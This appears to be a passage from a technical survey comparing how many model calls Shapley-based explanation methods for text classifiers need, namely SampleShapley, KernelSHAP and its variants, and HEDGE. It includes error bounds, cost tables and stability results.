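The error in a word's SampleShapley score depends on how many orders are sampled and how much the word's marginal contribution varies between them, not on how many orders exist. If the marginal contributions have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the score after m random orders is σ/√m. A few hundred orders can therefore be representative even for a 20-word text, which has about 2.4 × 10^18 of them. Similarly, a random poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country as for a city.

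"Not" contributes −0.1 in half of all orders and 0.7 in the other half, so its mean is 0.3 and its standard deviation is 0.4. The standard error is 0.08 after 25 orders and 0.04 after 100. Reducing the 95% margin of error (1.96 standard errors) to 0.01 takes (1.96 × 0.4 / 0.01)², or about 6,150 orders. "Film" contributes the same amount in every order, so one order is enough. A three-word text doesn't need sampling, since eight calls give the exact answer, but a word with the same standard deviation as "not" in a 200-word text would also need about 6,150 orders.

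Štrumbelj and Kononenko make the same calculation for the worst case. A contribution to a probability lies between −1 and 1, so its variance σ² cannot exceed 1. At that variance, getting 99% of scores within 0.01 of the true value takes about 65,000 draws per feature, regardless of the number of features. The variances they measured across 23 datasets and eight kinds of classifier were much lower, between 0.03 and 0.44 for the most variable feature value in each dataset. On small datasets where they could compute exact values, about 1,000 draws per feature gave a reasonably low error, and with more than 10,000 all the scores were very close to exact. Classifiers that had learned little needed few draws, because their output hardly changed with the input.

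They also note that the number of draws can vary by feature. If each feature gets draws in proportion to its variance, the total depends on the sum of the variances. In their measurements, this sum was never above 1.62 and didn't grow with the number of features. It was 0.92 for a dataset with four features and 0.28 for Arrhythmia, which has 279. At the 99% standard, a sum of 0.28 requires about 18,000 draws, or 36,000 calls. Walks give every feature the same number of draws, so the number of orders depends on the most variable feature. With a variance of 0.03 for that feature, it takes about 2,000 orders, or more than 500,000 calls.

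So separate draws can need far fewer model calls than walks when a few features out of hundreds have most of the effect on the prediction, as may happen in a long review with a few decisive words. Some trial draws would first be needed to find out which features' contributions vary. Even so, explaining one boosted classifier's prediction on the Arrhythmia dataset took over an hour on a 2010 laptop, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko considered their method less suitable for several hundred features or more.

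In practice σ is unknown, but one can estimate it from the contributions recorded so far and stop sampling when the standard error is small enough. This stopping rule treats the average as normally distributed. Maleki and colleagues criticize Castro, Gómez and Tejada for the same assumption, which is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity. The objection matters most for short runs. Suppose a word contributes 0.9 in one order out of 50 and nothing in the others. Then 60% of 25-order runs will miss the effect, and in those runs the estimated score and standard error will both be zero.

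### A guarantee that holds for any number of orders

Maleki and colleagues instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range r of the contributions, meaning the largest possible value minus the smallest. After m independent orders, the probability that a word's score is off by ε or more is at most

2 exp( −2mε² / r² )

For contributions between −1 and 1, r is 2 and the expression becomes 2 exp(−mε²/2). To cover all n words at once, one adds up their failure probabilities, which gives 2n exp(−mε²/2). Setting this to an accepted failure probability δ and solving for m gives

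m ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the requirement is:

| Words | Orders | Calls with walks | Calls with separate draws | Calls for every subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,350 | 107,000 | 214,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 200 | 7,190 | 1.44 million | 2.88 million | 1.6 × 10^60 |

The number of orders grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so each doubling of the length adds about 555 orders. Most of the growth in model calls comes from the length of each walk. The 20-word text takes 27 minutes and the 200-word text about six hours at the 65 calls a second that Yang and colleagues measured for BERT. For texts of up to 16 words, running the model on every subset takes fewer calls than sampling enough orders to meet the guarantee.

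The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the widest spread that the range permits. A classifier that returned 1 for texts with an odd number of words and 0 for the rest would have such a spread, since every added word would move the output by a full 1 or −1. A sentiment classifier that behaved like this would be useless. Any knowledge of the actual spread brings the number down quickly. These are the orders needed to get the single word "not" within 0.05 with 95% confidence:

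| Method and what one knows | Orders |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, contributions lie between −1 and 1 | 2,952 |
| Chebyshev, standard deviation is 0.4 | 1,280 |
| Hoeffding, contributions lie between −0.1 and 0.7 | 473 |
| Normal approximation, standard deviation is 0.4 | 246 |

Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance instead of the range. When only the range is known, Hoeffding's inequality requires fewer orders if δ is at most 0.23, according to Saavedra-Nieves. Adding up the failure probabilities of all the words is also cautious, because it assumes that no two failures happen in the same run. This raises the required number of orders only slightly, because the number of words enters the formula through a logarithm.

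### Filling the gaps with random values

The calculations so far assume that v(S) takes a single call, as it does with deletion or padding. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead define v(S) as the classifier's average output over every possible combination of values for the absent features, with all combinations equally likely. Computing that average exactly would take exponential time. In earlier work, they avoided it by retraining the classifier on each subset of features, which made the method depend on the learning algorithm and the training data.

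In 2010 they solved this by sampling the fillings as well. Each draw pairs a random order with one random input. The features that come before the target in the order keep their real values, and the rest take their values from the random input. The classifier runs on this mixture twice, once with the target's real value and once with its value from the random input. A draw still takes two calls, however many fillings are possible.

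Applied literally to text, this would put a random vocabulary word in each gap. Later implementations usually fill the gaps from a dataset instead, so the values at least come from real inputs. Mitchell and colleagues did this in their tabular experiments, but they averaged over 100 fixed background rows for every coalition, so each v(S) took 100 model runs. They needed this average because their exact reference values used the same 100 rows.

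Random filling adds no calls to a draw, but it adds variance, as in Lu's example of the word "plot", so reaching the same accuracy takes more draws. If the variance between orders is 0.16 and random filling adds another 0.04, a standard error of 0.01 requires 2,000 draws with one filling each. A fixed placeholder with the same variance between orders would require 1,600. Averaging 100 fillings per draw would reduce the number of draws to 1,604 but require running 160,400 fillings instead of 2,000.

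If the orders contribute variance A and the fillings contribute variance B, a draw that averages k fillings has variance A + B/k and takes k times as many model calls as a draw with one filling. The total number of calls needed for a given accuracy is then proportional to kA + B, which is lowest when k is 1. Using extra calls in SampleShapley to sample new orders therefore reduces the error more than using them to average many fillings for each coalition.

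### Paired orders and stratification

Choosing the orders less independently can reduce the error without more calls. The simplest way is to follow each random order with its reverse, which statisticians call antithetic sampling. The two orders in the first example, "bad, film, not" and "not, film, bad", were such a pair. They gave the exact answer because "not" comes after "bad" in exactly one of them, so each word gets the interaction once, which averages to half. Any order paired with its reverse does this for "not bad film", so two paired orders are more accurate than the 6,150 unpaired ones.

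Pairing removes all the variance caused by an interaction between two words, but only part of the variance caused by an interaction among more. If an effect appears only when k particular words are all present, pairing reduces the resulting variance by a fraction 1/(k − 1), compared with the same number of unpaired orders. That fraction is a half for three words and a ninth for ten.

*Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) found that estimates often converged more than twice as quickly with pairing on well-conditioned data, where no feature is close to being a combination of the others. Pairing helped little on poorly conditioned data, possibly because many near-duplicate features create interactions among large groups. Mitchell and colleagues compared five existing methods using boosted decision trees and six tabular datasets with 8 to 107 features.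 Pairing had the lowest error on all six datasets.

They then developed several ways to spread the orders more evenly. One extends the pairs to groups of 2(n − 1) orders that differ from each other as much as possible, and it beat pairing on all six datasets once there were enough samples. Another uses Sobol sequences (number sequences that cover a space evenly), and it had the lowest error every time in a test on eight images, each divided into 256 tiles. Most of the other methods were not clearly better than pairing in that test. Explaining one image with 100 orders took 25,700 model calls and about 40 seconds, and generating the orders took less than a quarter of a second with either of these two methods. Both therefore add little time for the same number of orders, but a full group for a 200-word text has 398 orders and takes about 80,000 calls. Pairing is easier to justify as a default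 because it takes one line of code and works with any even number of orders.

Stratification instead divides a word's contributions by its position in the order and samples each position separately. "Not" always contributes −0.1 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes last, so only its contribution in the middle position varies. Sampling the three positions equally cuts the variance of the estimate to a third, and putting nearly all the draws in the middle position cuts it to about a ninth. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that, with a suitable number of draws in each position, the variance is never higher than with ordinary random orders.

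Castro, Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, report gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case. But a contribution at a chosen position takes two calls, while a walk supplies one contribution per call. Stratified sampling therefore needs fewer calls than walks only if it cuts the variance by more than half, and a 30% reduction is not enough. The version that Mitchell and colleagues tested also needs at least 2n² contributions before it can save any calls. That is 800 for 20 words and 80,000 for 200, so they left it out for their two widest datasets.

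A more radical change is to stop measuring marginal contributions. A word's Shapley value is the average output over coalitions that contain the word minus the average over coalitions that don't. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) estimates these two averages separately, so a single call can update the score of every word. For a fixed number of calls and n words, its bound on the squared error grows with log n, while earlier bounds grow in proportion to n. Going from 20 to 200 words would raise the bound by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 10. However, this comparison leaves out the constants, which could be less favourable. Estimating the averages separately also gives up the benefit of subtracting outputs for two nearly identical texts, which cancels most of what the outputs have in common.

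### Measured error at different numbers of orders

In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested how many samples the 2009 estimator needs to give stable scores. They measured instability by scoring the same input repeatedly and dividing the average difference between two runs by the average size of the score. Averaged over all the variables in 20 inputs, instability was usually below 0.1 with more than 1,000 samples, and they used 1,000 in the rest of their experiments. The standard error formula implies an instability of about 0.05 for "not" after 1,000 orders.

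The measure is misleading for a word like "bad", which has a Shapley value of 0 although it changes the output in every order. As the number of orders grows, the difference between runs and the average size of the score both shrink, so their ratio stays near 1.4. A text with many such words would look unstable at any sample size, even if all its scores were accurate.

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measured the error directly on three artificial games small enough to compute exactly, before using their estimator to study which inputs a robot controller relies on at each stage of a task. They tried 2, 6, 12, 24, 128 and 512 orders, with 64 repeats each, and the error fell steadily as the number of orders grew. With 128 orders, the mean absolute error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the exact scores (1 means the same ranking) was above 0.89 in all three games. This agrees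 with theory, since contributions with a standard deviation of 0.4 would give a mean absolute error of 0.028 after 128 orders.

For a 20-word text, 128 orders take about 2,600 model calls and 1,000 orders take about 20,000. Neither check used long texts. The standard error formula also holds for long texts, but whether 128 or 1,000 orders are enough depends on how much each word's contribution varies from order to order and how close the words' scores are.

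## How many samples does KernelSHAP need before the word ranking settles?

Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on masked texts, but it weights the samples so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. It makes one model call per sample, plus one each for the empty and full texts. In the most detailed test on text, 8,000 samples were still not enough for two runs to rank the words of a review in nearly the same order.

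### How a regression can give Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced KernelSHAP and showed that the Shapley values are the scores β(j) that minimize

Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ β(j) ]²

The outer sum runs over every coalition except the empty and the full one, and the inner sum runs over the words in S. The weight w(S), called the Shapley kernel, is

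w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions with |S| words. For the empty and the full text, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match those two outputs exactly. KernelSHAP therefore fixes the surrogate's constant at v(∅) and requires the scores to add up to the full text's output minus the empty text's output. This is the efficiency axiom.

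In "not bad film", the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones each have a weight of 1/3. The Shapley values of 0.3, 0 and 0 match the outputs for "film" and "not bad" exactly and are off by 0.4 on each of the other four. They have the smallest total squared error of any three scores that add up to 0.3.

In longer texts, the kernel gives much more weight to very small and very large coalitions than to those in between. With 20 words, each one-word text has a weight of 0.05 and each ten-word text has a weight of about one millionth. Most of this difference comes from C(n, |S|), which divides the weight for each size among all the texts of that size. There are 184,756 ten-word texts and only 20 one-word texts. The rest comes from |S| × (n − |S|), the number of ways to pair a kept word with a removed one, which is 100 for a mask that keeps ten words and 19 for a mask that keeps one.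 Masks with more of these pairs have more influence on the regression coefficients, and dividing by the number of pairs cancels this. Every coalition size then has the same total influence on the scores, as it does in the Shapley formula.

LIME's kernel instead favours only the texts close to the original. The table shows how each method divides its total weight among the sizes of text, for 20 words and LIME's default settings:

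| Words kept | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| 15 | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| 19 | 14.8% | 10.4% |

KernelSHAP gives equal weight to a word's effect on the prediction when it appears alone and the effect of removing it from the full text. LIME gives almost no weight to the word's effect alone. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's kernel is chosen heuristically, so its scores violate efficiency or another of the properties that only the Shapley values satisfy together.

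LIME and KernelSHAP are similar enough that a LIME run can supply Shapley estimates with no new model calls. LIME removes each possible number of words equally often, so one can keep its outputs, replace its weights with 1 / [k × (n − k)] for a text with k of its n words kept, and add KernelSHAP's two constraints.

KernelSHAP usually draws masks with probabilities proportional to w(S) and then weights them equally. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that this estimates the same values as drawing masks by coin flips and weighting them afterwards. GLIME changes LIME in the same way, by using the weights to draw the masks instead of applying them afterwards.

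### Why a small sample scrambles the ranking

Like LIME, KernelSHAP would need only 21 well-chosen calls for a 20-word text if the classifier's output were a sum of individual word effects. All of its sampling error comes from interactions between words, and the regression spreads this error over every word, including words that are not part of the interaction.

Suppose KernelSHAP draws only two masks for "not bad film". If one mask keeps only "not" and the other keeps only "bad", the scores are −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and 0.8 for "film", because the three scores must sum to 0.3. If the masks keep "not film" and "bad film" instead, the scores are 0.7, 0.4 and −0.8. "Film" goes from the highest score to the lowest, even though it never changes the output. SampleShapley would give "film" a score of 0 in every run, because it measures how much the output changes when each word is added.

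More samples reduce this error but don't change its nature. In a long review, most words have little effect on the prediction, so even a small error can change their ranking.

### The stability study

Yang and colleagues measured how much the word ranking changes between runs that differ only in the random seed. They used Captum, a library of explanation methods, to explain the predictions of two fine-tuned BERT classifiers. One labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other, for the MNLI dataset of sentence pairs, predicts whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each dataset, they took 500 validation texts with balanced labels, ran each method with five seeds and averaged the agreement between pairs of runs.

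The table gives the rank correlation between runs, the number of words that two top-five lists share, and the seconds per text. KS stands for KernelSHAP with the given number of samples.

| Method | Yelp correlation | Yelp top 5 | Yelp seconds | MNLI correlation | MNLI top 5 | MNLI seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KS, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
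| KS, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20 |
| KS, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89 |
| SampleShapley, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128 |

According to Yang and colleagues, earlier work typically used 25, 200 or 2,000 samples. With 200 samples, two runs on the same Yelp review with different seeds share about one of their top five words.

They set 0.40 as an acceptable correlation and write that KernelSHAP usually needs thousands of calls, or roughly 33 seconds per text, to exceed it. On Yelp, the 33-second setting used 2,000 samples and reached a correlation of 0.37, which is below the threshold. It passes only on MNLI. The threshold is also lenient, because two runs can meet it and still disagree about most of the ranking.

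The paper's running times are also inconsistent. According to the introduction, KernelSHAP takes about 183 seconds per Yelp review, but the table lists that time for SampleShapley. The slowest KernelSHAP setting took 123 seconds.

### Comparing the two methods at equal cost

SampleShapley with 25 orders takes about 25n calls for a text of n tokens (the words and word pieces that BERT reads), so its row isn't comparable to KernelSHAP's row with 25 samples. For a 150-token review, that is about 3,750 calls, so the fair comparison is with KernelSHAP at thousands of samples. SampleShapley with 25 orders makes fewer calls than KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples on any text under 320 tokens, and its rankings agreed much better on Yelp.

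In another test, Yang and colleagues measured how well shorter SampleShapley runs agree with a 25-order run on Yelp. Two orders reached a correlation of 0.52 and five reached 0.69, while KernelSHAP reached 0.51 with 2,000 samples and 0.70 with 8,000. On a 150-token review, two orders take about 300 calls and five take about 750, so SampleShapley needed roughly a seventh to a tenth as many calls as KernelSHAP for about the same agreement.

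This test uses SampleShapley as its own reference, which would be unfair to KernelSHAP if the two methods were converging on different scores, but they seem to be converging on the same ones. If both estimate the same values with independent errors, their expected agreement is roughly the square root of the product of their stabilities. For KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples on Yelp, the expected agreement is √(0.63 × 0.84) = 0.73, close to the measured 0.70.

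For the top five words, however, KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples was slightly more stable than SampleShapley with 25 orders on both datasets. SampleShapley's lead on Yelp must come mostly from the lower part of the ranking, where many words resemble "film". Someone who wants only the few most important words has less reason to prefer SampleShapley.

The running times are a poor guide to the number of calls here. At KernelSHAP's measured speed on MNLI, 128 seconds is enough for about 11,500 calls, or 25 orderings of a 460-token text, but MNLI sentence pairs are usually a few dozen tokens long. The SampleShapley code may have run its calls one at a time instead of in batches, or it may have also scored the padding at the end of each text. In either case, a better implementation could be much faster.

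Lundberg and Lee found the opposite in 2017, with KernelSHAP more accurate than SampleShapley for the same number of calls. They tested two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only three of 100. Their KernelSHAP used Lasso, which suits the second tree especially well because 97 of its features should score 0. Their SampleShapley also drew separate orders for each feature, which takes about twice as many calls as using each order to score every feature. Neither study shows which method is generally more accurate for the same number of calls.

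### Low squared error with an unstable ranking

KernelSHAP's smallest setting, 25 samples, gives the regression only 25 equations and one constraint to solve for one unknown score per token. On a text of 150 tokens, infinitely many sets of scores fit all the outputs perfectly, so the ranking depends largely on how the software chooses among them.

With 25 samples on Yelp, the mean squared difference between runs was 0.00 to two decimals, the lowest in the table. It rose to 0.82 at 200 samples, then fell to 0.03 at 2,000 and 0.01 at 8,000. The peak probably comes from reviews with nearly as many tokens as samples. For these reviews, the equations barely determine the scores, so small errors in the fit produce huge positive and negative values. With far fewer samples than tokens, software often picks the smallest scores that fit, and two sets of tiny scores are always close to each other.

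The word ranking can therefore be unstable even when the squared error is low and there are plenty of samples. If 150 scores add up to at most 1 and most are near zero, two sets of scores with unrelated rankings can have a squared difference well below 0.001. Yang and colleagues likewise warn against judging an explanation's reliability by squared error alone.

### Longer texts, and how many samples would be enough

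Stability fell as texts grew longer in both datasets, and Yang and colleagues saw a marked drop even at 20 tokens. They suggest that short phrases can strongly affect a label and that a random mask is less likely to include a given phrase in a long text. This doesn't fit the Shapley kernel very well, because the chance that a mask keeps both words of a given pair is 36% in a 20-word text and 41% in a 200-word text. A simpler explanation is that the same number of calls has to determine more scores. With 2,000 samples, a 20-word text has 100 calls per score and a 200-word text has ten. The scores also lie closer together when more words share the same total.

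A rough extrapolation from the results at 8,000 samples suggests that the correlation between runs would reach 0.9 at about 42,000 samples on Yelp and 23,000 on MNLI. If the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, m, the correlation should be m / (m + c), where c depends on the texts. The real numbers are probably higher, since the measured correlations rose more slowly between 2,000 and 8,000 samples than this formula predicts. At 65 calls a second, 42,000 samples take almost 11 minutes per review.

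One can also estimate the required number of samples during the run. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, propose stopping when the largest standard error among the scores is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. They estimate the standard errors by computing KernelSHAP scores from several small batches of the samples and measuring how much the results differ. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so an early estimate of the error can be used to predict the number needed. If the largest standard error is 10% of the gap after 500 calls, reaching 1% takes 100 times as many, or 50,000.

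This rule is sensible for estimating the size of the scores, but it does not guarantee a stable ranking. If the gap is 0.5, the rule allows a standard error of 0.005, and dozens of words in a long review may have scores that differ by less than that.

### Pairing each mask with its complement

The easiest improvement is to follow each random mask with its complement, which keeps the words the first mask removed. For "not bad film", suppose the random masks keep "not" and "bad", so their complements keep "bad film" and "not film". The output for "not" alone gives "not" a score of −0.1. Adding "not" to "bad film" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.8, a score of 0.7. The regression averages the two scores to 0.3. In the same way it gets 0 for "bad", which leaves 0 for "film", so these four masks and the two fixed texts give the exact Shapley values.

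Like SampleShapley's paired orders, paired masks remove all the error from interactions between two words, but not from interactions among three or more. If the words in a 20-word text interact only in pairs, 19 suitable pairs of masks are enough to remove all the error. That takes 40 model calls, including one each for the empty and full texts.

Covert and Lee measured the gain from pairing on 100 predictions from each of four datasets, three tabular and one with the activity of 100 genes. Without pairing, KernelSHAP needed between 2.5 and 13.7 times as many samples for the same squared error, and about nine times on average. They proved that pairing lowers the variance of each score in a modified, unbiased version of KernelSHAP. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved that pairing also helps the original version.

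In practice, the unbiased version needed between 24 and 1,269 times as many samples as the original without pairing, and the original's bias was negligible. The original compares the outputs with the masks it drew, so the error from an unlucky draw affects both sides of the regression and partly cancels out. The unbiased version replaces one side with its theoretical average, so this error no longer cancels.

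Yang and colleagues describe a KernelSHAP that draws each mask independently, so their results may understate how well the method can perform. The widely used SHAP library pairs masks and avoids repeating them. Their study is worth repeating with that library, because even a fourfold reduction in squared error would cut the extrapolated 42,000 samples to about 10,000.

### Leverage SHAP

Drawing masks in proportion to the Shapley kernel wastes calls when the input text is short. With a 20-word input, 30% of the draws keep exactly one word or remove exactly one, so about 590 of 2,000 calls go to only 40 different masked texts. About 56 calls go to masked texts that keep ten words.

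Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, choose masks by their leverage, a standard measure of how much one equation can influence a regression. They prove that a mask's leverage is 1 / C(n, |S|), so every text size should come up equally often. Their method, Leverage SHAP, also pairs each mask with its complement, never repeats a mask, and corrects the weights so that the target stays the same. With 2,000 calls on 20 words, it runs each of the 40 texts that keep 1 or 19 words once, and about 115 texts of every other size.

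They prove that a number of calls proportional to n log n is enough to get close to the best possible fit, for a fixed accuracy and failure rate. The resulting bound on the squared error of the scores is

ε × γ × (sum of the squared Shapley values)

where ε shrinks as the number of calls grows and γ is the error of the best linear fit relative to the variation that it explains. Without interactions γ is 0. For "not bad film" it is 5.3, so the guarantee is weak for exactly the kind of text in which words modify each other. In their experiments, the accuracy of all the regression methods got worse as γ rose.

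On eight tabular datasets, with 10 model calls per feature, Leverage SHAP had on average about half the squared error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. On the four datasets with 60 to 101 features, closer to the number of words in a paragraph, it reduced the error by 29% to 49%. Doubling the number of calls would also roughly halve the squared error. Pairing masks helped more, reducing the error by a factor of about four or more in every setting of one experiment. Someone who already pairs masks can expect a modest further gain from Leverage SHAP, with almost no added computing time.

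### Surrogates that can represent interactions

A linear surrogate leaves all interactions in its error, so a surrogate that can represent them should need fewer calls. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a surrogate f to the outputs, compute its exact Shapley values and then correct them. This works because the Shapley values of v equal those of f plus those of v − f, by the additivity axiom. They estimate the Shapley values of v − f from the surrogate's errors on the sampled masks, and each call updates the correction for every word. A better fit makes these errors smaller, so the correction adds less noise.

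The strongest version, Tree MSR, uses an ensemble of decision trees as f, since the exact Shapley values of trees are easy to compute. One tree that splits on "not" and then on "bad" can reproduce all eight outputs for "not bad film" without using "film". A flexible model can overfit its samples, which would hide its errors, so Tree MSR trains ten ensembles, each on 90% of the samples, and measures each one's errors on the other 10%.

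With 40n calls, Tree MSR's mean squared error across eight tabular datasets was on average 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's and 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. Compared with Leverage SHAP, Tree MSR was over 200 times better on one dataset, only slightly better on another and worse on a third. For datasets with 30 or more features, the explained model was itself a random forest, which is easy for a tree ensemble to imitate. A language model may well be harder to imitate. With few calls, Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP because the trees have too little data to learn from.

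*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) is designed for small numbers of model calls. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the output for an untested mask from the outputs for similar masks and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It learns from the outputs which words matter most in measuring that similarity. ShaplEIG starts with n + 1 masks drawn as in Leverage SHAP. It then repeatedly runs the model on whichever of up to 1,024 candidate masks should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

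Unlike EAGLE, ShaplEIG uses the earlier outputs to choose each mask. If most of a text's interactions involve "not", it can test more masks that separate "not" from its neighbours, whereas Leverage SHAP treats all masks of the same size alike.

Rundel and colleagues compared ShaplEIG with KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP, SampleShapley and the tree-based method of Witter and colleagues on 15 problems with 8 to 101 features or other players. With up to 512 calls, ShaplEIG had the lowest error overall, and other methods beat it only over short ranges of call counts and by small margins. Part of the gain comes from its Gaussian process surrogate, but the same surrogate usually did worse with randomly drawn masks.

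None of the experiments with pairing, Leverage SHAP, Tree MSR or ShaplEIG described here used text. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) includes language tasks in its tests of a newer, related tree-based method. To address the instability on text, Yang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the scores.

Pairing and Leverage SHAP are so easy to try that the lack of tests on text is a minor objection. For ShaplEIG, computing time is a bigger obstacle. Updating the surrogate took up to about two minutes per call with 16 or fewer players, and up to 25 minutes with about 100. At 65 calls a second, BERT could process all 65,536 coalitions of a 16-word text in 17 minutes, less time than nine of ShaplEIG's slowest updates at that size. ShaplEIG makes sense when a single call takes a lot of computing time, as in most of the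 problems that Rundel and colleagues tested, where each call meant retraining a model.

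## How does HEDGE build a tree of phrases, and what does the tree cost?

HEDGE divides a text into smaller and smaller phrases until only single words remain, scoring every phrase along the way. It uses no random masks or word orders, so two runs on the same text produce the same tree and scores. The "generation" in its name refers to the tree. When HEDGE removes a word, it puts a padding token in its place instead of generating a new word.

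*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduced HEDGE because scores for single words do not show how words combine. In one example, a classifier labels the review "a waste of good performance" NEGATIVE. LIME picks out "waste" but does not show how it affects "good". In HEDGE's tree, the phrase with the highest score is "waste of good", so a reader can see that "waste" overrides "good".

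### How the tree grows

A span is a run of neighbouring words. HEDGE works as follows:

1. Start with the whole text as one span.
2. At every place where a span could be divided, compute the interaction between the two parts.
3. Divide the text at the place with the lowest interaction.
4. Score the two new spans.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every span is a single word.

A text of n words takes n − 1 divisions. Words that strengthen each other's effect on the predicted label should stay together longest.

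For two parts a and b and a set S of other spans, the interaction is

γ(a, b, S) = v(S ∪ {a, b}) − v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S ∪ {b}) + v(S)

where v is the probability of the predicted label. This is the same quantity that came to 0.8 for "not" and "bad" earlier. Its size can depend on which other spans are present, so HEDGE averages it with the Shapley interaction index:

φ(a, b) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × γ(a, b, S)

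The sum runs over every set S of the other spans, and M is the total number of spans, counting a and b. The sets of each size have the same total weight, as in the Shapley value.

The number of terms in this sum grows exponentially with the number of spans. HEDGE therefore uses only the m spans nearest to a and b, assuming that a phrase interacts most strongly with its neighbours. Chen and colleagues set m to 2. The index is still exact for the first two divisions, because there is at most one other span, but it is an approximation from the third division on.

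To score a span, HEDGE runs the model on the span alone and subtracts the highest probability of any other label from the probability of the predicted label. With two labels, a span scores 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the predicted label.

The classifier from the earlier example labels "not bad film" POSITIVE, and HEDGE builds its tree in two steps:

| Step | Possible division | Interaction |
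|---|---|---|
| 1 | not / bad film | 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| 1 | not bad / film | 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0 |
| 2 | not / bad | 0.8, with or without "film" |

HEDGE splits off "film" first, so "not bad" stays together for one more step. The span scores are 0.6 for "not bad", 0 for "film", −0.2 for "not" and −0.8 for "bad". These scores are more informative than the Shapley values of 0.3, 0 and 0, because they show that "not" and "bad" each point to NEGATIVE alone but point to POSITIVE as a phrase.

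Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a real review. BERT correctly labelled the review POSITIVE, and its tree kept the phrase "not a bad" together. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word, labelled it NEGATIVE. The LSTM's tree showed no interaction between "not" and "bad", which suggests that it had simply reacted to "bad".

Chen and colleagues describe the rule as finding the weakest interaction, but their formula picks the lowest value, which can be negative. In the review with "great" and "wonderful", where either word alone or both together raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4. The formula would separate these two words before it separated two words with no interaction.

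The sign also depends on the predicted label. If the classifier labels a longer review NEGATIVE, v is the probability of NEGATIVE, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" becomes −0.8. HEDGE would then tend to split "not bad" early, and the reader might never see the main phrase that counts against the prediction. Using the absolute value of the interaction would avoid both problems.

### Counting the calls

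Chen and colleagues give HEDGE's complexity as O(n), meaning that the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. They also write that SampleShapley with 100 samples takes 200 times as much computation. They do not show how they got this number, but it is consistent with SampleShapley making 2 × 100 × n model calls, with separate draws for each word, and HEDGE making n.

Scoring each word alone does take n calls. The paper's AOPC tests, in which HEDGE came first, use only these word scores, which would be the same without a tree. The claim is fair for the word scores, although SampleShapley with walks would take only about 100 times as many calls. But the claim leaves out the search for divisions, which takes nearly all of HEDGE's calls.

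The text can first be divided in n − 1 places, then in n − 2, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2 candidates. If m = 2 means one neighbour on each side, each candidate has up to four possible sets S, and computing γ takes four outputs for each set. That makes at most 16 calls per candidate and 8n(n − 1) for the tree. The paper's wording could also mean two neighbours on each side, which would raise this limit fourfold.

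| Method | Calls for 20 words | Calls for 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE, word scores only | 20 | 200 |
| HEDGE, full tree, upper limit | 3,040 | 318,400 |
| HEDGE, one word split off the end each time, outputs stored | 382 | 39,802 |
| SampleShapley, 100 orders, separate draws | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| SampleShapley, 100 orders, walks | 2,100 | 20,100 |

For a 20-word text, building a HEDGE tree takes roughly as many model calls as running SampleShapley with 100 orders. For a 200-word text, the tree could take up to 318,400 calls, about 16 times as many as SampleShapley with 100 orders. At the 65 calls a second that Yang and colleagues measured for BERT, 318,400 calls take 82 minutes.

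Storing the outputs saves many of these calls, because most candidates far from the latest division recur unchanged at the next step. The third row of the table shows the saving for a very lopsided tree, which would take 1,444 calls for 20 words without storage. Even with storage, the number of calls grows with the square of the text's length. Scoring the spans takes few or no extra calls, because the formula for γ already includes texts in which only one span remains.

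The tree is worth building only if you want phrases, not just word scores. HEDGE can explain a sentence with a moderate number of model calls. For a long review, it would be sensible to explain one sentence at a time, or to start the tree from sentences instead of the whole text.

### What HEDGE gives up

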